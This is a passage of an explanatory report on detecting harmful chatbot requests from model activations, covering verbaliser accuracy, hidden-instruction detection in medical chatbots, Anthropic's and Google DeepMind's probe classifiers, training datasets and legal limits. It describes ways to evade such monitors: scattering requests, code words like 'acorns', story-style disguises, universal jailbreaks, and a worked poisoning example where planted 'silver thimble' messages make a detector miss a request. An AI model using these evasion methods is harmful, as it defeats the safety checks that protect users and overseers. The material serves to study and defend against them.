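He then had a language model rewrite each account to make one claim false, leaving nearly all the wording unchanged. In one case, it changed a user's interest in trademark compliance to an interest in copyright compliance. The true account beat the altered one only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test used 35 conversations, and the 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes chance.

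The size of the errors explains the difference. Denamganaï measured how much each change to a description increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. Substituting another conversation's description increased it by about 24 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, but a single false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove one false claim from an otherwise good description.

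A moderator's decision may depend on that one claim. "The user wants to find out where the presents are" and "the user wants to record where the presents are" differ only slightly, but the household would block only the first.

The experiment covers only one released pair of models, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation, not claims about what the model intends. It also assumes that the original descriptions were true, although verbalisers are known to invent details. Denamganaï considers the reconstructor a generous substitute for a human monitor because it was trained with the verbaliser and has access to the real activation. But a person could also compare the two descriptions with the conversation, and would easily see whether it was about trademarks or copyright. The result is therefore better evidence of how weakly training punishes false claims than of how well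 people would detect them.

The experiments are evidence against the two models developing a private code in which words lose their usual meanings. When an outside model reworded the descriptions, the median change was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The descriptions seem to convey information mostly through the ordinary meanings of their words, even though some of their claims are false.

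### Testing knowledge, causes and accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model represents but cannot report. They gave Qwen3-8B texts for which they knew the author's age group, historical period or native language. Qwen usually identified these more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, and this held for nearly all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

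This is better evidence than most that a verbaliser can do more than recover text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when reading the text alone, so a company protecting a small model may learn more by giving the message to a larger model than by using a verbaliser.

In another test, the researchers came closer to asking for the reason behind an answer. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then asked it one in which the square marked a wrong option. If Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. They then had a language model try to infer the cause from a description of the activation at the square.

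Scores on this test rose early in training, but neither further training nor the team's improvements raised them again. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite work in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A moderator who asks whether a request would have passed without the mouse's route is asking the same kind of question, so it would be safer to remove the route and run the request again.

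For a short period at the end of training, the team had a language model check each description against the text and reward accurate claims. This reduced invented details and made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When the team used the reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by writing vague descriptions, which would give a moderator little more information than "harmful content detected".

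The reward also excluded claims the judge could not check, including claims about a writer's intent, which often matter most in a disguised request. To reward those claims correctly, a builder would need examples in which someone had established the intent.

### Looking for hidden instructions in medical chatbots

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested a verbaliser as a safety monitor. They gave Gemma-3-27B hospital discharge letters and medical images, some containing hidden instructions. These instructions told the model either to leave out illnesses and write a reassuring summary, or to favour particular drugs while appearing neutral. Each kind was presented both as a fake style guide and as a forged system command.

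A verbaliser that Fraser-Taliente's team had released described the activation at every token of Gemma's answer. A separate language model, GPT-oss-120b, then looked for signs of a hidden instruction. It saw either the descriptions or the answer, but never the original input. The table shows the share of the 50 letters that it flagged:

| Hidden instruction | Form | Flagged from descriptions | Flagged from answer |
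|---|---|---|---|
| Omit illnesses | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Omit illnesses | Forged command | 90% | 2% |
| Favour drugs | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Favour drugs | Forged command | 14% | 0% |

It flagged at most 4% of the letters without hidden instructions. On the 19 images, it flagged 79% to 95% of the manipulated cases from the descriptions and 21% to 53% from the answers.

These are strong results for a verbaliser with no training for the task. Text inversion matters less here because the monitor only has to detect the instruction, and it could do that by recovering the instruction's words from the activations.

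But comparing the verbaliser with a check of the answer is a weak test, since the attacks were meant to leave the answer looking normal. A detector that reads the input has a better chance of finding the instruction. Hauke and colleagues cite a linear classifier on activations that, on average, missed 1.4% of injected instructions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs, with much less computation. Those figures come from other data, so they do not prove that the classifier would have outperformed the verbaliser on the medical cases. Hauke and colleagues prefer the verbaliser partly because an operator can cover a new attack by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt instead of collecting labelled examples. They did not test this on an unforeseen attack, because their prompt already described the attack types in the experiment.

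The monitor also mostly missed the most effective attack, a forged command to favour drugs. The command worked on all 50 letters, but the judge flagged only seven of them from the descriptions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the host model, the judge still caught at least 98% of the omission attacks, but it flagged the forged drug command only 12% of the time, the same rate as for clean letters. A description that contains nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the input is safe.

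A second experiment compared 20 clinical requests labelled as unsafe, such as requests to fabricate trial data, with 20 benign clinical questions. This time the verbaliser also described Gemma's activations while Gemma read the request. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests, and for 11 of those the judge found signs of a safety concern in the descriptions of activations from before the answer began. It found none for the benign questions. Signs of concern also appeared among the six unsafe requests that Gemma answered, so they did not predict a refusal.

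The verbaliser was not trained for this task either, so the experiment is evidence against the claim that every detector must learn from labelled harmful inputs. But the experiment was small, and the requests were openly unsafe. There were no false alarms among the 20 benign questions, but with so few questions the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 14%. Hauke and colleagues expect the signal to cause too many false alarms on sensitive but legitimate medical questions. The experiment also did not test whether the descriptions identified what made each request unsafe.

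### From the topic to the reason

Suppose a verbaliser describes the disguised request as "a children's story about a mouse, a hidden object and a route through the house". The description may be correct and could help a reviewer see why a probe reacted, but it gives only the topic. To explain why the request breaks the rule, the reviewer also needs to know that the object is the child's present and that the story would reveal where it is.

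The policy still has to come from outside the activation, so someone would have to give it and the description to a reviewer or another language model, which could make its own mistakes.

Ordinary harmful and benign labels cannot test whether a verbaliser provides the deciding fact, because it can often get the verdict right from the topic alone. The test set needs requests on similar topics with different verdicts, and a label for the fact that decides each one:

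| Request | Deciding fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A child wants a story about a mouse's route past the wrapping paper | It would reveal where the presents are | Block |
| A child wants a story about a mouse who wraps presents | It asks for no location | Allow |
| A child wants a story about a mouse's route to a lost slipper | The location is not that of the presents | Allow |
| A parent wants to record where the presents are | The parent already knows | Allow |

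A tester could use such a set by adapting Denamganaï's method. For each request, the tester writes one correct account and one rival that changes only the deciding fact. A reader then chooses between them using the verbaliser's description, without seeing the request. The more alarming account should be correct half the time, so that a reader who always chooses it does no better than chance. The set should include both plain and disguised requests, because a verbaliser that succeeds on "Where are my presents?" may fail on the mouse story.

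A second group of readers should make the same choice from the request alone. If they do better than the first group, the description doesn't help a reviewer understand the request, although an auditor may still want to know what the host model represented.

The tester also has to check whether the fact stated in the description affected the system's decision. Suppose changing the mouse's destination from the presents to the slipper makes the system allow the story, but the description stays the same. The description then leaves out whatever changed the decision.

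Such a test would need about 200 independent pairs of accounts to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from chance, while Denamganaï's experiment had only 35 conversations. People would also have to agree on the deciding fact in each pair. That may be harder than agreeing on a verdict, which WildGuard's annotators did not always do.

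## Evidence from systems in use: Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran the largest tests of activation-based moderation, using probes they built to protect their own chatbots. Both published results in January 2026. Anthropic's system guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's probes look for cyberattack requests in messages to Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research papers, notes that Anthropic's probe reads all of Claude's layers and covers both the user's message and the answer, while Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer and covers only the user's input.

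### From written rules to labelled examples

Anthropic's system builds on a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language describing restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests then wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.

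The team translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. In the birthday household, the constitution might restrict "finding out where the presents are" and permit "asking for a bedtime story". The model would then write both kinds of mouse story, with each story labelled according to the rules.

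The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and varied the examples more. In a test on chemical weapons, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types left out of its training, while Claude alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Because the team made several changes together, we cannot tell how much the harmless examples contributed.

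Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained classifiers with a larger model prompted with instructions alone or with instructions and 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests. They also improved with more training data and, generally, with more kinds of obfuscation in that data. This is some of the best evidence that obfuscated examples help, but it may not apply to probes, because these classifiers are guard models, which read text.

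In Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 from red-teamers who had been attacking other classifiers, so the study could not show how well the probes would resist someone trying to defeat them.

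### Reading the answer together with the question

The original system used one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports that attackers could get past both by scattering a request among harmless material or by having Claude answer in code words. For example, if the child asks the chatbot to call the presents "acorns", the answer "The acorns are behind the boiler" looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer.

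The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question. They then paid outside red-teamers to try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the system answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation, which gave the team a reason to try probes.

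### Training on labels for whole exchanges

The probe scores each token as Claude writes, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges.

Suppose two stories begin with the same sentences about a mouse waking up. One then reveals where the presents are, and the other is about baking a cake. Ordinary training treats every token in the first story as harmful and every token in the second as harmless. If the two stories are equally common, the probe does best by giving their shared opening a score of 0.5, even though the opening contains nothing harmful.

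Cunningham and colleagues solved this by changing how much each point in the text counts. At each token, they average the probe's totals, w·h + b, over the latest 16 tokens. If we call this average z, the weight of that point in training is

weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over all points in the exchange)

Points where the probe gives a high probability of harm therefore count most. This invented example uses an exchange with only three points and the penalties from logistic regression.

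| | Opening | Middle | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total, z | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Weight | 0.6% | 4.7% | 94.6% |
| Penalty if the exchange is labelled harmful | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Penalty if it is labelled harmless | 0.05 | 0.31 | 2.13 |

If the label is "harmful" and all three points count equally, the average penalty is 1.50. Most of that comes from the opening, so training would push the opening's score up. With the new weights, the penalty is only 0.20, and the probe can keep treating the opening as harmless. If the label is "harmless", the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the new weights raise the penalty from 0.83 to 2.03. The new weights suit a system that stops an answer as soon as one score is too high.

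The weighting alone would let the probe fit a harmful label by finding a single alarming word. Averaging over 16 tokens makes this harder because the evidence has to persist. If 15 tokens each have a total of −2 and one has a total of 10, the average is −1.25, which is still on the harmless side.

Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both reduced them most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number.

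The probe needed only about a quarter of the available training exchanges, and adding more did not improve it, whereas Sharma's guard models kept improving with more data. This may be because a linear probe has far fewer parameters, so it stops benefiting from extra examples sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report the fraction they used but not the size of the whole collection, so the result does not show that a handful of examples would be enough.

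The probe learned to reproduce the scores that a guard model built on Claude Sonnet 4 gave each exchange. Training the probe on the original harmful and harmless labels worked about as well.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts it had not used for training. Attacks succeeded in about 1.4% of them, nearly the same rate as with a guard model built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, even though the team had set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A chemistry teacher might therefore notice more mistaken flags from the probe than from the guard models, though the average user would not.

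The probe and the guard model also ranked the attacks less similarly than two guard models did, which suggests that they detect different things. Combining their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. The team chose the weights for combining the scores that worked best on the test data, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. But equal weights did almost as well, so the overestimate is likely to be small.

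The production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade. The probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × the probe's total + 0.45 × the guard model's total

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

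In an earlier cascade, a small guard model did the first check, using 77% of the total compute and escalating about 10% of the traffic. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removes that 77%, and escalating 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10% nearly halves the rest. The new system therefore needs about 0.23 × 0.55 = 0.13 of the old one's compute, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

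In a cascade, the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the final decision catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 90% overall.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

At these rates, the probe would escalate 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would flag 500. We cannot work out how many of the 500 are harmful from the flag rate alone. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and the system catches 90 of them. The other 410 flags are then false, and the precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 90/500 = 18%.

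The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful exchanges:

| Harmful exchanges per million (assumed) | Caught, at 90% | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The false positive rate is below 0.05% in every row. A system can therefore affect very few of its users even when most of its flags are wrong.

If only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, at least 99.8% of the 55,000 that the probe escalates are harmless. So many false alarms are tolerable only because the probe does not refuse the exchanges itself.

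In its post, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the rate on all traffic. If the post were right, there would be about 500 false flags and 90 correct ones, and precision would fall to about 15%.

The post also presents the figure as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and from classifiers trained on different rules. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Adding the probe mainly reduced the computation the system needed.

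Anthropic has since released models with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that those on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, take effect in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes sessions where intervening was correct. In September, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its successor, Fable 5.1, cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless uses. The 5% and 0.05% figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and the two figures cover different subjects. These figures also describe the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show what any probe contributed.

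### How much the red-teaming proves

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final Claude system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to defeat than earlier versions. Red-teamers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the earlier cascade. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable, we would expect about 1.7 such vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate for the original two-classifier design, that chance would be about 12%.

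Anthropic also ran the tests itself, chose the questions and used language models to grade the answers. The red-teamers were offered rewards of up to $35,000, but they were not the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, which work across most questions on a subject, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

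Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but outside researchers would need access to Claude's activations to repeat the probe experiments.

### Gemini: short examples and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens, such as an entire codebase. The activations for many inputs of this length are too large to fit in memory at once, and including them in the training data made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore tried to build a probe that could be trained on short inputs and still work on long ones.

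The listed training set is small. Its 3,175 prompts include 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several messages. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short attacks and labelled them. The team also describes training on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that look like attacks, but gives no separate count.

The table compares three designs trained without long inputs, one trained with them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash using only written instructions. Long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

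| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| New design chosen by the team | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A short harmful request barely changes the average of a million scores, and the attention probe has a similar weakness. Suppose it gives one harmful token 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a message of 1,000 tokens, that token has about 96% of the total weight. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it has only about 2.4%, because the ordinary tokens together outweigh it. Kramár and colleagues say that attention probes flag too many long inputs, but their results show that the probes flag too few.

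One remedy is to use only the highest-scoring token, whose score stays the same however much text surrounds it. But a longer input is also more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. The team trained one probe with attention, then switched it to taking the maximum score. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

As a compromise, the team's chosen design takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and reports the highest of these averages. A harmful passage is then averaged only with nearby tokens, and a single odd token has less influence. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that take maximum scores.

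The builder could therefore fix the failure either by adding long examples or by changing how the probe combines tokens. The second fix is an exception to the general advice that a detector needs examples of each kind of input it will receive. It works here because a long input contains the same sort of request as a short one, surrounded by more text.

Changing the design helped less with attacks that develop gradually. The chosen probe missed 26% of them, and Flash missed 14%. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, so more examples might well help, although the team did not test this.

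The results for disguised requests were mixed. Although the training set contained no jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% of attacks altered with existing jailbreak techniques, a smaller share than it missed of the unaltered attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as narratives, like the story about the mouse's route, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

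### Combining the probe with a language model

Flash performed well without training on labelled examples for this task. To compare detectors overall, the team used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash's weighted error was 2.0%, and the chosen probe's was 2.6%. The team had earlier given misses a fifth of this weight, and the probe then had the lower error, at 0.9% against Flash's 1.3%.

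This counts against the idea that a detector always needs labelled harmful inputs, and it differs from Sharma's finding that trained classifiers beat instructions. However, doing without those inputs in this way would cost the operator more than ten thousand times as much as running the probe.

The team also combined the two, using Flash only for queries on which the probe was uncertain. The best arrangement made fewer weighted errors than either alone. It sent about 8% of queries to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same arrangement. A cheaper version, costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash, also did better than Flash alone. These gains are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the team identified the best settings from the test results.

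When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Used alone, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts, or 7,000 in a million. If there were 100 attacks for every million harmless prompts and the probe caught 91 of them, only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed probes that now run in versions of Gemini available to users. The error rates they report come from test sets, but the rates on live traffic could be quite different.

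### Scores without reasons

Both systems produce scores without giving reasons for them. Their results support using activations to find harmful requests, but they are not evidence that activations can be used to explain a decision. They also show that a company can put a probe to practical use without being able to explain its decisions.

The base rate suggests that explanations would be most valuable for dealing with false flags. A reviewer who receives 500 flags, 410 of them false, has to find the 90 correct ones, and a score gives little help. An auditor would want to know why the Claude probe flags harmless science more often than the guard models do. If the probe reacts to chemical names, for example, the developers could add more chemistry lessons to the harmless training data.

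The guard model in the cascade cannot always supply the missing explanation, because the probe contributes more than half of the final score in Anthropic's system and can override the guard model. Suppose the system flags any exchange with a final score above 0, the probe's total is 3 and the guard model's is −2. The final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.75, so the system flags an exchange that the guard model scored as harmless. If the operator then asked the guard model for a reason, it would have to justify a decision that contradicts its own score. In the Gemini arrangement, no language model reads the requests that the probe scores highest, so the operator has no language model's assessment of them to report.

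An operator could still partly explain why the probe flagged an exchange. The operator can tell from the constitution which rules the training examples illustrated, and can see where in the exchange the probe's score peaked. For the mouse story, a reviewer might see the passage about the route highlighted beside the rule on presents. Because the training labels covered only whole exchanges, the operator would need to check that the score usually peaks on the passage that breaks the rule.

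The operator could also use an activation verbaliser on the flagged exchanges, but the verbaliser could invent a detail that leads the reviewer to uphold one of the 410 false flags.

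## Collecting and guarding the harmful examples

Before Anthropic and Google DeepMind could train their probes, people or language models had to write harmful examples, and someone had to read some of them and store them all. The danger of such a collection depends largely on whether it contains answers as well as requests.

### Requests are safer to keep than answers

A request for dangerous instructions rarely contains the instructions, so the builder of a detector that screens only inputs can usually leave working instructions out of the training set. Similarly, a family could give the builder a thousand questions like "Where are my presents?", including disguised ones, without giving away a hiding place. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* were trained on XSTest's 450 prompts, without any answers.

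There are exceptions. Someone may paste in half a recipe and ask what is missing, and a real request may name its intended victim.

A detector that also screens answers needs examples such as "The presents are behind the boiler". The builder can make these less dangerous by giving a false location or replacing the location with a placeholder. But if the placeholder appears only in harmful answers, the detector will learn to detect the placeholder, just as the probe in the worked case learned to detect questions. The harmless answers therefore need placeholders too, and the builder still has to test the finished detector on some unedited answers.

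Answers are also harder to label as harmful or harmless than requests are. Annotators of WildGuard's test set agreed less about whether an answer was harmful (0.50) than about whether a request was (0.55). They agreed most about whether the model had refused (0.72).

### Four sources of examples

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Privacy | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | High | Only what users have already tried | Serious concern | Some messages describe real plans |
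| Red-teamers | High for determined attackers | Deep but narrow | Little concern | Successful attacks work on a real system |
| Hired writers | Moderate | Whatever the policy lists | Little concern | The writers have to imagine the harm |
| Language models | Uncertain | Broad and cheap | Little concern | Needs a model willing to write such text |

Real harmful messages are hard to find. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, as in an example in the previous section, a builder would have to search ten million messages to find a thousand. Builders therefore tend to use an existing detector to pick out likely candidates. This saves time, but the selection will lack the disguised requests that the existing detector misses, which are the examples builders most need for training a new one.

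Language models can generate many of the missing examples, as they did in Anthropic's pipeline. But these examples may share a style that a probe learns to detect instead of the harm, which Tyagi and Heimersheim suspected had happened in their spam experiment.

### How one public collection combined them

WildGuardMix draws on all four sources. Its training part has 86,759 items, and the counts that Rao and colleagues give add up as follows:

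| Type of item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests with a model's answer | 35,642 | 41% |
| Synthetic requests alone | 36,237 | 42% |
| Items built around answers that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4% |
| Requests that people wrote for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
| Requests from real conversations | 1,888 | 2% |

To make the disguised requests, the team searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for likely attacks. GPT-4 separated each attack's purpose from its disguise, and the team combined several of these disguises with new requests, both harmful and harmless. WildJailbreak uses the same method and is larger, with about 262,000 requests and answers.

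The real conversations made up only 2% of WildGuard's training data, but when the team retrained the model without them, its F1 score on ToxicChat, a test set of real requests, fell by 10.3 points. Its F1 score for requests on the team's own synthetic test set fell by only 0.2 points. A builder who tested only on synthetic data might have concluded that real examples added little.

The labels on those real requests were doubtful. The team took them from OpenAI's moderation service without auditing them, and that service had an F1 of only 25.4 when the team tested it on ToxicChat. Either rough labels were good enough, or WildGuard improved mainly because it was trained on real users' writing, but we can't determine which from the experiment.

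GPT-4 labelled the synthetic items, and the team compared 500 of its labels with the majority vote of human annotators. The two agreed on 92% of requests, 95% of refusals and 82% of answers. At that rate, about 1,800 of 10,000 answers would have a label that most annotators would reject. A builder who wants to judge answers should therefore plan for more human checking than one who wants to judge requests.

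Rao and colleagues recognise that the collection could help someone create harmful content, and they planned to require people to accept terms of use before getting access. Such an agreement can restrict what people do with the data and give the publisher grounds to object to misuse, but it cannot stop someone from passing on a copy.

Rozenfeld and colleagues published GAVEL's code and datasets on GitHub. They had less to protect, because most of GAVEL's example texts are harmless by themselves.

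### The people who read it

In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a detector of toxic text. Their employer, the contractor Sama, paid them less than $2 an hour. One worker described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage.

Lawsuits over social media moderation also provide evidence that reviewing harmful material can damage people's mental health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a Kenyan lawsuit, lawyers filed a psychiatrist's diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators.

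These cases are good evidence that the work can cause serious harm, but not of how often it does. A settlement is not a court's finding, and people who sue are not a random sample of the workforce. Facebook's moderators also viewed videos and images, which may be worse than reading requests. The Time report is more relevant here because it concerned text that people read to train a detector.

Builders can reduce how much harmful text people have to read. For WildGuardMix, people labelled 1,725 test conversations and the 500 items in the audit, and models labelled most of the rest. It would also help to hide the answer from anyone judging only the request, let workers opt out of particular subjects, and limit the hours they spend on the worst ones. But somebody still has to read a sample, because a builder who relied entirely on GPT-4's labels would not have discovered that nearly a fifth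 of its labels on answers were in dispute.

### When possession is a crime

Sexual abuse material involving children is the hardest case, because a developer can break the law simply by having the examples.

Synthetic examples do not avoid the problem. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal in the UK even if AI generated them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* dates the law on "pseudo-photographs", images that merely appear to be photographs, to 1994. A developer can have a language model write mouse stories for a detector's training set, but generating these images for the same purpose would be the offence the detector is meant to prevent.

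Text can be illegal too. UK law forbids possessing any item that contains advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. A chatbot's answer could fall under this law, but a request alone normally would not. This is another reason to collect requests without answers.

These laws also made it hard to test whether an AI model would produce illegal material. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk if they ran them, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed.

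Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of abuse images and of written guidance. The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and allow ministers to withdraw the authorisation. Testers have no defence under the section until ministers have made the regulations and Parliament has approved them.

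Even then, the defence may not protect someone building a detector. It covers activities carried out in the course of, or in connection with, testing whether a technology can create prohibited material or was made for that purpose. An authorised tester could ask an image generator for illegal pictures to see whether it refuses. Keeping any resulting pictures to train a detector is a different activity, which the Act does not mention. A developer might argue that it is "in connection with" the test, but relying on this would be risky unless the regulations allow it.

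US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material. It offers a defence to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but this doesn't help anyone building a dataset. The EU's 2011 directive required member states to criminalise possession "without right", which allowed national exceptions. The same research could therefore be a crime in some member states but not others.

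### What developers use instead

Platforms usually detect known illegal images by hash matching. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of illegal files that the police or a charity has already identified. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that the platform never needs the original images and can block a match without anyone looking at it. The UK police database holds millions of files.

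Hash matching finds only material that someone has already identified. The government acknowledges in its factsheet that a border scan based on the police database would miss newly made images. Rules that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, finalised in November 2026 would require large platforms to detect unfamiliar abuse material in publicly shared content as well. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms would then need detectors that generalise to new images, even though most developers cannot lawfully hold the images normally used for training.

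A builder could get round this by combining detectors trained on lawful material. For text, one detector could be trained on sexual content about adults and another on ordinary mentions of children, and the system would flag messages that trigger both. GAVEL's rules work in a similar way. But a survivor describing what happened to her, a teacher planning a lesson on consent and a parent worried about a stranger's messages could all trigger both detectors. The builder would therefore need many such harmless examples, and a person to review flagged messages.

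A developer could also send its detector to a body that may lawfully hold the material, which would test the detector and return only the error rates. This is harder with a probe than with a guard model, because the body would have to run the host model to obtain the activations, and a company may not want to hand over its main product. It is also unclear whether the body could safely send back the activations instead, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph, and nobody has settled whether this could include activations computed from an illegal image.

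### Guarding the collection

Even a lawful collection needs protection. The simplest safeguard is to give people only the part they need. Someone fitting a probe needs only activations and labels, while someone investigating a false alarm needs only the text of the message that triggered it. Requests, answers and successful attacks can go into separate stores so that one stolen password does not expose everything, and a log can record who opened what.

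Activations should not be treated as anonymous, and they need the same protection as the text. Activation oracles learn partly by recovering the words around an activation, so anyone with a good oracle might recover parts of a request from activations that the builder thought were harmless.

Deleting old examples reduces the damage from a leak and protects the users who wrote them. But activations from one host model may be useless for another, so a builder who deletes the text may not be able to retrain the probe when the company changes models. A reasonable compromise is to delete private messages on a fixed schedule and keep synthetic requests longer, because a synthetic request doesn't have to reveal anything about a real person.

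Builders also have to look for examples that someone has planted. In the worked case, suppose someone who wants to get past the detector contributes harmless messages mentioning a silver thimble until these make up 5% of the benign examples. Suppose also that the host model represents the thimble strongly, as a fourth number that is 3 when a message mentions it and 0 otherwise. The average of that number is then 0.15 for the benign examples and 0 for the harmful ones. The difference-of-means rule gives the thimble a weight of −0.15, and the threshold moves slightly, from 0.245 to about 0.234.

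The disguised story about the mouse's route scored 0.28, so the detector still catches it. If the mouse carries a silver thimble, the score falls by 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, to −0.17, and the detector misses the story.

Every planted message in this example has a correct label, so checking labels would not reveal the problem. The builder would have to notice that a rare phrase appears only among the benign examples, or that one contributor supplied all of them. Recording the source of each example makes both checks possible. Wrong labels are easier to find. One way is to train a detector on part of the data and have people reread the examples where its confident prediction differs from the label.

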